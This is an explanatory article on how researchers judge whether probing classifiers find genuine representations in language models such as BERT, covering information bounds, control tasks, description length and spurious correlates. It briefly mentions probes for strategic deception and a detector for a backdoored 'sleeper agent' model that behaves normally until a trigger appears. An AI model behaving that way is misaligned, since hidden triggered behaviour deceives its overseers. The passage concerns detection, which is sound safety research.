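# Criteria for deciding whether a probe has found a genuine internal representation in a language model

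## What a probe is and what its success leaves open

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property of a text from the internal activity of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The property may be grammatical, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, or more ambitious, such as whether a statement is true. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from vectors representing single words. Researchers have since built probes for truthfulness and strategic deception (*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, 2026).

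A successful probe shows that a researcher can recover a property from the model's activity. People usually want to make the further claim that the model represents the property. If a model represents truth, an auditor might be able to check whether it believes what it writes. But if the probe has only picked up a quirk of the sentences it was trained on, the auditor learns about those sentences rather than the model's beliefs.

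### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Older systems gave each word one fixed vector regardless of context, a limitation that Millière (2024) describes in *Language Models as Models of Language*. Modern models revise each vector using the vectors around it, through a series of processing steps called layers.

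Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain the process with the prompt "New Orleans is in". In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "Orleans" picks up information from "New" and the vector at "in" picks up information from all the words before it. Then a small neural network transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A good model ranks "Louisiana" near the top and "aardvark" near the bottom.

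An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Each layer adds its results to the vector it receives and passes the sum on, so the activation after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h₀ + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added),

where h₀ is the starting vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, point out that this lets information persist from layer to layer. What an early layer wrote may still be there long after it has served its purpose, which will matter below.

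Much of the evidence about grammar comes from BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it, so each position can attend to the words both before and after it. The model predicts a missing word from the activation at the gap. The standard version has 12 layers, and each activation holds 768 numbers. BERT is small and old by now, but it makes for clear illustrations.

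### Training and testing

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives the example "The man with the children ___ at us". The missing verb should be "waves", not "wave", because the subject, "man", is singular.

To build a probe for the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the model, records one activation from each (say, the one at the subject noun in layer 6) and labels it singular or plural. A linear probe multiplies each of the activation's 768 components by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. This gives the activation h a score of w·h + b, which another function converts into a probability between 0 and 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the probe's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the probe gives the correct label a lower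 probability. The trained weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score reflects how far along that direction an activation lies.

Researchers then test the probe on activations from sentences they didn't use to train it. The probe receives only the activations, not the words. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. Harding counts a probe as successful when its average loss on the unseen examples falls below some threshold.

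Researchers often report accuracy, the share of examples the probe gets right, or AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen plural example higher than a randomly chosen singular one. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks every plural example above every singular one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the order is fully reversed.

Probe scores can be very high. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) found that linear probes on BERT removed nearly all uncertainty about whether nouns and verbs were singular or plural, at every layer. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. A simple linear detector picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. They argue that this can be good enough for an alarm, which doesn't have to explain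 what it detects. Claims about what a model represents need more evidence than a high score.

### Two senses of "representation"

In machine learning, "representation" often just means an internal activation. In this weak sense, every language model has representations, and no experiment could show otherwise.

Harding uses "representation" in the thicker sense that philosophers of cognitive science use, in which a representation helps to explain what a system does. In this sense, it can be true or false that a model would have failed to choose "waves" if it had not represented the subject as singular. A representation could also explain a mistake. Harding imagines BERT wrongly judging "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggesting that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. The suggestion makes sense only if something inside the model stands for parts of speech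 and can stand for the wrong one. Harding allows that all such explanations may be false, but even saying so requires an account of what would make them true.

The two senses are easy to confuse because a probe can succeed in either case. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a climate model as a comparison for a network whose activations let probes recover the state of a game board. An observer can identify jet streams in the climate simulation, yet nobody would say that the model understands them. Probes might likewise recover the board from a network that doesn't understand it. Later work found a simpler encoding of the board than the first probes had suggested, which weakens this worry for that network but does not remove it in general.

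Philosophers also separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state, and the content is what the state conveys, for instance that the subject is singular. Harding takes the vehicle to be the whole pattern of activations that one place in the model produces across a task's inputs, rather than a single activation. One can't learn anything about grammatical number from a single list of 768 numbers without knowing how the list would have differed for a plural subject.

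The same activations can carry several kinds of information at once. The activations for "The man with the children" may encode whether each noun is singular or plural, and also the structure of the sentence, such as which noun is the subject of the verb. The part of the model that turns these activations into an output operates only on their numerical values. A researcher chooses how a probe decodes those values, and nothing guarantees that this part of the model decodes them the same way.

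### When the probe does the task itself

Suppose that "man" occurs hundreds of times in the training sentences, always with the label "singular". The word is easy to recover from the activation at that position, so a flexible enough probe can memorise a label for each noun ("man" singular, "children" plural, "dogs" plural). It can then pass the test, because the test sentences, though new, use the same nouns. The memorised list is in the probe, and the model might contain nothing that groups singular nouns together.

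*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can reach a high score by memorising word identities. Control tasks, which give words random labels, help detect this.

Besides memorising answers, a powerful probe could compute them itself. Lasri and colleagues cite a proof that, under a weak assumption, a model's activations contain as much information as the original sentence. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore work out from the activations anything that can be worked out from the words. Given the activations for "The man with the children", for example, it could determine that the subject is singular, even if the model never had. Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which are less able to compute the answer themselves, though others dispute that simplicity is the right test.

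### When the probe reads a correlate

In many sentences, the noun nearest the verb is the subject. A probe trained on ordinary text might therefore do well by detecting the number of the nearest noun rather than that of the subject. The two differ in a sentence that begins "The man with the children", where the subject is singular and the noun nearest the verb is plural. In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli and colleagues call an intervening noun of the opposite number an attractor.

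Even a perfect score on sentences with attractors doesn't settle the matter. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why with a little arithmetic, which carries over to grammatical number. Let T be 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and let N be the same for the nearest noun. Compare a score that equals T with one that mixes in half of N:

| Opening of the sentence | T | N | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
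|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man with the child | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The man with the children | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The men with the child | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The men with the children | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores rank every plural subject above every singular one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But the mixed score changes when "child" becomes "children", even though the subject stays the same.

Real probes show the same thing. Klein trained linear scores to tell surgeons from nurses in short biographies, on data where gender matched occupation nine times in ten. On one model, 65 of these scores were statistically tied with the best on AUROC. When Klein changed only the person's gender, the tied scores shifted by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons and nurses.

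A single test sentence does not rule out every correlate. "The man with the children" would expose a probe that relies on the nearest noun, but not one that relies on the first noun, because the first noun is the subject. Exposing the second probe takes a sentence like "With the children, the man waves". Correlates can also interfere in unexpected ways. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe for sentence structure did worse when the intervening noun matched the subject in number, as in "the man with the child", apparently because it then tended to attach the verb to the wrong noun.

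### When the model makes no use of what the probe reads

Even if a probe reads the subject's grammatical number from the activation at "man" without relying on a list or a correlate, the model may not use that activation to select the verb.

BERT predicts the missing verb from the last-layer activation at the gap, so the last-layer activation at "man" cannot affect the prediction. Lasri and colleagues could still tell almost perfectly from nouns' last-layer activations whether the nouns were singular or plural. They call an encoding "functional" if the model relies on it and "spurious" if a probe can find it but the model does not rely on it.

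Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, looked for the point at which the subject's own activation stops affecting the verb. They trained probes on activations at the subject, then altered BERT's activations along the directions the probes had found to reverse the subject's number. In layers 10 to 12, this had no effect on whether BERT predicted "is" or "are". When they instead trained probes and altered activations at the verb's position, BERT predicted the wrong verb nearly every time. BERT was therefore still using the number information in those layers, but in a place and a form that the first probes had missed. Hao and Linzen caution that an edit with no effect cannot prove that the model does not use a property, since the edit may have missed the encoding that the model relies on.

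A probe can find information that the model seems never to have used. Belinkov reports that Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

### The proposed criteria

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

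- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a given input.

Harding sets no separate criterion for correlated properties, but accounts for them in the tests by requiring that an experiment on one property leave information about the others nearly unchanged.

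Herrmann and Levinstein ask when an internal state deserves to count as something like a belief, and set four standards:

- Accuracy: what one decodes from the state is mostly true, on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs are logically consistent and survive rephrasing.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state, as one relies on a belief, in producing its output.

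Harding takes conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse and makes them testable, without presenting them as a new theory. She regards these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions, because rival theories would combine them differently. But she allows that working researchers could treat them as "crudely necessary and sufficient" in a wide range of experiments.

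Harding's tests are also an ideal that no experiment fully meets. A perfect test of use would check an intervention against every plausible probe for the property and every other property the activations might carry. A real experiment trains some probes and controls for some properties, and the more it covers, the better it supports the claim. Harding holds that how much support is enough depends on what one is trying to explain.

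Herrmann and Levinstein hold that representation itself also comes in degrees. A state can meet each of their standards more or less fully, and the more fully it does, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. On their view, a model could have a state that is only partly belief-like, and more evidence would not change that.

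## Whether the activations carry the information

Harding's information criterion requires that a pattern of activations carry information about a property. To make this testable, Harding measures information in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A probe's loss then gives a lower bound on how many bits of information the activations carry about the property.

### From a probe's loss to bits of information

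Let Z be a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and let h be the activation. The entropy H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at h. The conditional entropy H(Z|h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference between them:

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h).

H(Z|h) depends on the true probability p of each label given each activation, which nobody knows. A probe offers its own probability q instead, and its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ q for the correct label. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split the expected loss into two parts:

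expected loss = H(Z|h) + average divergence of q from p.

The divergence is zero when the probe's probabilities are exactly right, and positive otherwise. The expected loss therefore can't be lower than H(Z|h), which gives

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − expected loss.

Suppose singular and plural subjects are equally common, so that H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe has an average loss of 0.25 bits on unseen sentences, the same as if it always gave the correct label a probability of 84%. Then at most 0.25 bits of uncertainty remain, and the activations carry at least 0.75 bits about number. The same loss implies less information when one label is much more common. If nine in ten subjects were singular, H(Z) would be only 0.47 bits, and a loss of 0.25 bits would show that the activations carry at least 0.22 bits about number.

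Harding counts activations as bearing information about a property if and only if one can find a successful probe for it. A single probe can confirm that the information is there but can't rule it out, because a badly chosen probe may have a high loss even when the activations determine the property. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from low accuracy that a model doesn't encode a property. The measured loss also has some sampling error because the test set is finite.

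Harding argues that success on unseen examples also meets the philosopher Nicholas Shea's condition that a correlation must hold for a single underlying reason and not by coincidence. A coincidence in the training data would usually disappear in new data. But a memorised list of nouns can pass the same test, so the test is not enough on its own.

### Why the raw text carries at least as much

A language model computes its activations from the text using fixed weights. By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, no computation on the text can increase its mutual information with a property. So the activations can't carry more information about the subject's grammatical number than the sentence does.

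As mentioned earlier, they don't carry less, either. The proof by Pimentel and colleagues assumes that no two sentences produce the same activations. This is a weak assumption if one ignores rounding, because there are far more possible vectors of real numbers than sentences. One could then, in principle, run BERT backwards and recover the sentence S from its activations:

I(Z;S) ≥ I(Z;BERT(S)) ≥ I(Z;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(Z;S).

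The two ends are equal, so the middle must equal them too.

The proof doesn't require BERT to have learned any grammar. It also holds for a network with random weights, provided that different sentences still produce different activations. It applies to every property that the sentence determines, including whether the sentence contains an even number of e's. A criterion that requires only mutual information is therefore very easy to meet.

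Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a probe that finds the information. They argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound on how much information the activations carry.

They then estimated how much BERT adds to fastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. For English words, the uncertainty about part of speech (noun, verb and so on) was 3.61 bits. A probe on the fastText vectors left 0.39 bits of uncertainty, and a probe on the activations of a multilingual BERT left 0.23. BERT added 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. It seemed to carry more information than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested, and in Turkish it seemed to carry 0.13 bits less.

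A negative gain is impossible in theory, since one could recover the word from BERT's activation and look up its fastText vector. With limited training data, the probes had failed to extract all the information in the activations. Pimentel and colleagues took this as a sign that the field needs a measure of how easily a probe can extract information, and left developing one to others.

### Information that a limited decoder can extract

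*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone else.

Xu and colleagues therefore fix a set V of permitted decoders before measuring anything. H_V(Z|h) is the lowest expected loss that any decoder in V can reach when it receives h, and H_V(Z) is the lowest it can reach without h. The usable information is

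I_V(h→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h).

If V contains every possible decoder, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it measures how much the activations improve a linear probe's predictions. The data-processing inequality then no longer holds, because decrypting a message can raise its usable information from almost nothing to a great deal. A language model's layers could likewise make the subject's number linearly readable where it wasn't before. Conversely, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

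This answers the objection, but whether the activations carry information now depends on the choice of V, and someone has to justify that choice.

A researcher may also want to know what the activations add to some simpler baseline B, such as the word's fixed vector. The obvious method is to probe each separately and subtract. In *Conditional probing* (2021), John Hewitt and colleagues give both probes the baseline instead. One probe receives B with zeros in place of the activation, and the other receives B and the activation together. The difference in loss estimates

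I_V(h→Z|B) = H_V(Z|B) − H_V(Z|B,h).

Suppose there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether "waltzes" is a noun or a verb. The word's fixed vector removes half a bit, and so does the activation, which mostly reflects the surrounding words. Subtracting one from the other gives zero, as if the model had added nothing. But if the vector and the activation provide different information, a probe that has both can remove the whole bit, and the activation's contribution under conditional probing is 0.5 bits.

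### Control tasks and selectivity

Even a limited decoder can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018 that has a layer of context-free word vectors (layer 0) and two layers that take in context. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Their procedure was as follows:

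1. Train a probe on the real tags and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
2. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real ones. A word keeps its random tag wherever it occurs, whatever the context.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract the accuracy on random tags from the accuracy on real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

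The comparison works only if each word keeps the same tag wherever it occurs. If every occurrence had a fresh random tag, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, and the comparison could not be used to measure memorising.

These are the results for layer 1, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
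| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was 97.3% accurate on the real tags, a tenth of a percentage point better than the linear probe. But it could also learn an arbitrary tag for almost any word, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the activations group words by part of speech. The linear probe memorised quite a lot too. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units reduced memorising with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to limit probes at the time, but it didn't reliably help.

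Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on layer 1, 96.6% on layer 2, and 96.3% on an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input and had no training on context. Layer 2 was hardly better than the untrained network in accuracy, but its selectivity was 31.4, against 26.0 for layer 1 and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from layer 2, so a probe there has to rely more on the part-of-speech information the model has computed.

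High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe succeeds by memorising individual words, but it doesn't show that the probe reads the right property. A linear probe that tracked the nearest noun instead of the subject could be just as selective.

Pimentel and colleagues object that a lookup table is the ideal solution to a control task, so preferring selective probes means preferring probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising a great many words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests had pointed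 the opposite way. Activations carry the identity of the word, and a random tag depends on nothing else, so selectivity is best read as a joint measure of the probe and the activations, which is close to how Hewitt and Liang describe it themselves.

The disagreement may also be smaller in practice than it sounds. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) found control tasks almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments, to the fixed-vector comparison that Pimentel and colleagues prefer.

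For properties of single words, researchers still use Hewitt and Liang's method nearly unchanged. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each distinct word in a part-of-speech dataset a random tag and relabels the training, validation and test sets to match. Belinkov finds it less clear how to apply the method to properties of whole sentences. Most sentences occur only once, so a probe can't do well on the test set by memorising them.

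*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls to check whether its probes rely only on an activation's position in the model's step-by-step reasoning. The probes predict whether "patching" an activation, which means copying it into another run of the model, will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by detecting the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, which keeps the link between labels and position but removes any other link between labels and activations. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest had a higher AUROC than the shuffled-label control. The average gap was about 0.26 on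 Qwen 2.5 7B and slightly larger, about 0.28, on Llama 3.1 8B.

This approach should also work for other kinds of property, but a researcher has to suspect a particular shortcut before building a control for it.

### Description length

Selectivity depends heavily on the probe's design, as the table shows. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that directly accounts for the probe's complexity.

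In one thought experiment, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If Bob also had Alice's trained probe, a label to which the probe gave probability q would take −log₂ q bits to send. A label at 50% would take 1 bit, and one at 99% about 0.01. The total would be the probe's loss, summed over the data. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice has to send that too, and a probe that contains a long list of memorised words takes many bits.

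Voita and Titov calculate the price in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels, and saves bits on weights that don't need to be precise. In the online code, she never sends the weights:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. With 45 possible tags, each costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those labels, from the same random starting point.
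3. Alice uses the probe to compress the next block of labels.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat the process with blocks of roughly doubling size until Bob has all the labels.

If a simple pattern links activations to labels, the probe learns it early and needs few bits to encode the labels in later blocks of data. Arbitrary tags continue to take many bits, because the probe can't predict a word's tag until it has been trained on that word.

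Voita and Titov ran Hewitt and Liang's control task on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The code lengths here are for the variational code, in thousands of bits:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

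At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This makes some sense, because a context-free vector can't show whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, and the random tags don't depend on context. But the random tags took far more bits to send. The variational method also removes units that a probe doesn't need, and at layer 0 it left 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones.

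Code length was also more stable than accuracy. In eight of ten probe designs at layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy changed with the random seed, while their ranking by code length did not.

Description length thus guards against a success that comes only from a large probe or many labelled examples, but no particular number of bits marks the point at which a model starts to encode a property. Voita and Titov tested a version of ELMo with random weights above layer 0. In a second dataset, sending part-of-speech tags from layer 1 of this version took 273 thousand bits, compared with 209 thousand for the trained model and 483 thousand for layer 0 alone. Even a random mixture of neighbouring words therefore made the tags much easier to predict.

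A short description length may still be evidence about a model's behavior. Belinkov reports that Lovering and colleagues found a correlation between how easily a property can be extracted, measured by description length, and how consistent a model's predictions are with that property.

### Simple probes or expressive ones

The argument for simple probes is that they are less able to compute the property themselves. Barez and colleagues note that when only a complex probe succeeds, it's hard to tell whether the model encodes the property in a complicated form or the probe computes it from something else. They cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues on a related method, which matches a network's activations to a proposed explanation of its behaviour. If the mapping can be complex enough, even a network with random weights can be made to fit an arbitrary explanation.

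The argument for expressive probes is that a model may encode some things nonlinearly. Hewitt and Liang also tested probes on finding, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically. Even after they tuned the probes for selectivity, the best was a network with two hidden layers, which scored 92.8%. A bilinear probe, the nearest equivalent of a linear one, scored 91.0%. They concluded that the bilinear probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure.

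Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, argue against relying on any one classifier. On one task, they found that the accuracy of the same classifier varied by as much as 8% between training runs. They also found that linear (flat) boundaries could perfectly separate the parts of speech in the activations of four of the five models they tested. The exception was RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, though a linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of its training examples.

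In one of Hewitt and Liang's examples, "Environmental Systems Co.", the more expressive probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct tag, singular proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the expressive probe combined separate signals for plurals and proper names in a way that the model itself might not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the expressive probe is the better guide because it made fewer mistakes overall. They are right if the aim is to estimate how much information is present, but a more accurate probe can be more misleading about the form that information takes inside the model.

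Current advice favours simple probes but does not require them. Barez and colleagues recommend using the least expressive probe that will do, along with control tasks, a comparison with random activations, and results from several seeds and data splits. They also suggest checking description length and taking extra care when a linear probe fails but a nonlinear one succeeds. Pimentel moved in a similar direction in a later paper with other colleagues, which, according to Belinkov, recommends reporting accuracy across a range of probe complexities and looking for probes that are both simple and accurate.

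### Locating information and standing in for the model

Harding's information criterion places no limit on the probe. Given the proof by Pimentel and colleagues, almost any property that the text determines could meet the criterion, with a good enough probe and enough data. Harding adds limits later, when she tests whether the model uses the information, because researchers use probes for two different purposes that call for different limits.

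Researchers can use probes to locate information in a model. An expressive probe is little help because it can succeed almost anywhere in the model. A more limited probe often succeeds only in a run of intermediate layers. Those layers are good places to try interventions, which take too much compute to run on every activation. A researcher can use a linear probe this way without believing that the model reads the information linearly.

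The other job is to stand in for the downstream system, the part of the model that turns the activation into an output. This system never produces an explicit label such as "singular", so nobody can simply look up how it interprets an activation. Harding uses a set of probes as proxies for the ways it might do so, and proposes two constraints on which probes belong in the set:

- Linearity: every probe in the set is linear.
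- Size: the set contains no smaller probe of the same family that does at least as well.

The linearity constraint is easy to justify when the downstream system is linear. For other cases, Harding points to evidence that models often read information linearly even when they could do otherwise. The size constraint can allow a much larger probe that is only slightly more accurate. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the probe with 1,000 hidden units was a tenth of a point more accurate than the one with 10, so the constraint doesn't exclude the larger probe if accuracy is the measure of success. Harding allows exceptions to both constraints and leaves a full account of plausible proxies as an open problem.

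She also fits control tasks into this scheme. If the downstream system can't be reading the property by memorising, a probe that can memorise is a poor proxy for that system. But the assumption that the system can't be memorising could be false, because the layers above an activation usually have far more weights than a probe and may well store facts about individual words.

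## Whether the probe tracks the property or a correlate

A control task can expose a probe that memorises words, but not one that reads the wrong property. Suppose the noun nearest the verb has the same number as the subject in 90% of sentences. A researcher trains two probes to predict the subject's number and tests them on 1,000 new sentences from the same source. One probe reads only the nearest noun. The other reads the subject but gets a random 10% of sentences wrong, so both probes are about 90% accurate.

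| Probe | 900 sentences where the nouns agree | 100 sentences where they differ | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the nearest noun | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Reads the subject, with random mistakes | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The overall scores are identical. More sentences from the same source won't help, because the nouns will agree in nine-tenths of those too. The researcher has to separately score the sentences in which the nouns disagree. If there were no such sentences, even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the probe tracks the property or a correlate.

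If singular and plural are equally common, knowing the nearest noun's number reduces uncertainty about the subject's number from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. Activations that encode only the nearest noun's number therefore carry 0.53 bits of information about the subject's number, and could meet Harding's information criterion for it without encoding it separately.

### Why a probe uses a correlate it doesn't need

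*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe for the subject's number will often also use the number of the nearest noun, even when the activations encode the subject's number perfectly. For example, suppose one component of the activation, s, encodes the subject's number and another, n, encodes the nearest noun's, with positive values for plural. Suppose also that s is larger in magnitude when the two nouns conflict. The sentences closest to the probe's decision boundary are then those where the nouns agree, and a probe trained to maximize its margin will give n some weight because that moves these sentences farther from the boundary.

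| Opening of the sentence | s | n | Score s | Score (s + n)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The men with the dogs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| The men with the dog | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| The man with the dogs | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.41 |
| The man with the dog | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |

Both scores classify every sentence correctly. But many training methods tend to produce the probe with the largest margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary (a score of 0) to the nearest example. The pure score has a margin of 1 and the mixed score 1.41, so these methods tend to produce the mixed one.

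A maximum-margin probe gives a correlate some weight whenever the correlate also separates the examples closest to the boundary of a probe that uses only the property. Under mild conditions, probes trained with the usual logistic loss approach the maximum-margin solution if trained long enough.

The proof assumes that the property and its correlate occupy separate components of the activation, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without that assumption. In one, they trained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradictions in the dataset, MultiNLI, often contain words such as "nobody" and "never", so they used only examples without such words, which gave the model no reason to encode negation. They then trained probes to detect negation on data in which negation and contradiction were correlated to varying degrees.

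When negation and contradiction were uncorrelated, the probe's accuracy in detecting negation was about 50%, which is chance. Accuracy rose with the correlation, even though the model was the same, because the probe was detecting contradiction. The 50% result shows only that this probe couldn't find negation in the activations, not that negation was absent from them, but the higher accuracy was still misleading.

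In another test, the activations did encode the concept, and probe accuracy was about 94.5% with no correlation. Accuracy still rose as the correlation grew, which would make a researcher too confident in a correct finding.

Methods that remove a concept from a model often rely on a probe to find it, so they delete the wrong direction if the probe has found the wrong one. Null-space projection, for example, trains a linear probe, deletes the direction the probe found, and repeats both steps. In the table above, deleting the mixed direction turns the activation (1, 1) into (0, 0) and (3, −1) into (2, −2). The first activation no longer encodes information about the nearest noun, which the researcher meant to keep, while the second still encodes the subject's number.

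Kumar and colleagues applied this method to models that didn't use the concept, so a successful removal should have changed nothing. On MultiNLI, the model's accuracy at detecting contradictions eventually fell to chance at every level of correlation above zero that they tried. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60%. A researcher who took these drops as evidence that the models used the concept would have been wrong.

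Stopping concept removal early can also make a model more dependent on the concept. In an artificial task, the model had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the concept to remove was sentence length. When the two labels matched in 80% of examples, stopping as accuracy began to drop left the model more dependent on length than it was before removal.

A different method trains the model against a probe, so that the model learns activations from which the probe can't recover the concept. It reduced the model's reliance on negation in MultiNLI without eliminating it, and made no significant difference on the tweets.

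### Properties the model doesn't need

Models encode properties they don't need, so a successful probe could be reading the nearest noun's number, even though the model needs only the subject's number to choose a verb.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained older neural networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help. They trained a second network on the same number of ordinary pairs, and then probed both for tense on new sentences. They did the same for the number of the subject and of the object. These are the probe accuracies for one type of network, where chance is 50%:

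| Property | Network trained on ordinary pairs | Network trained with the property held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probes couldn't have succeeded by memorising the relevant words, because those words didn't recur between the training and test sets.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same type of network from random vectors and trained it on the full dataset, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That was still above chance, and holding tense fixed again made little difference.

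They also built an artificial task in which a network judged whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half the strings, where it did not affect the answer. A probe still detected the c well above chance, although less well in smaller networks.

Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a successful probe shows only that the activations encode some property correlated with the labels. The probe can't show which property that is, or how many such properties there are. A correlate could therefore explain the probe's success, even if the model doesn't use that correlate.

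### Breaking the correlation

The most direct remedy is to test the probe where the property and its correlate come apart. Kumar and colleagues turn this into a "spuriousness score":

|1 − A/A*|,

where A is the probe's accuracy on the conflicting examples and A* is the accuracy there of a clean probe. To get a clean probe for the subject's number, one could train only on sentences whose nearest noun is singular, so that the nearest noun can't help. The probe that reads only the nearest noun has an A of 0 and therefore a score of 1, the worst possible.

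Many probes rely only partly on shortcuts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that predict which capabilities a query calls for, along three axes. On ordinary queries, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three right 94.0% of the time, compared with 83.3% for a classifier that used only which words the query contained. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the probe's accuracy fell to 60.5% and the word-based classifier's to 38.6%. The probe seems to have relied partly on the wording and partly on something the word-based classifier missed.

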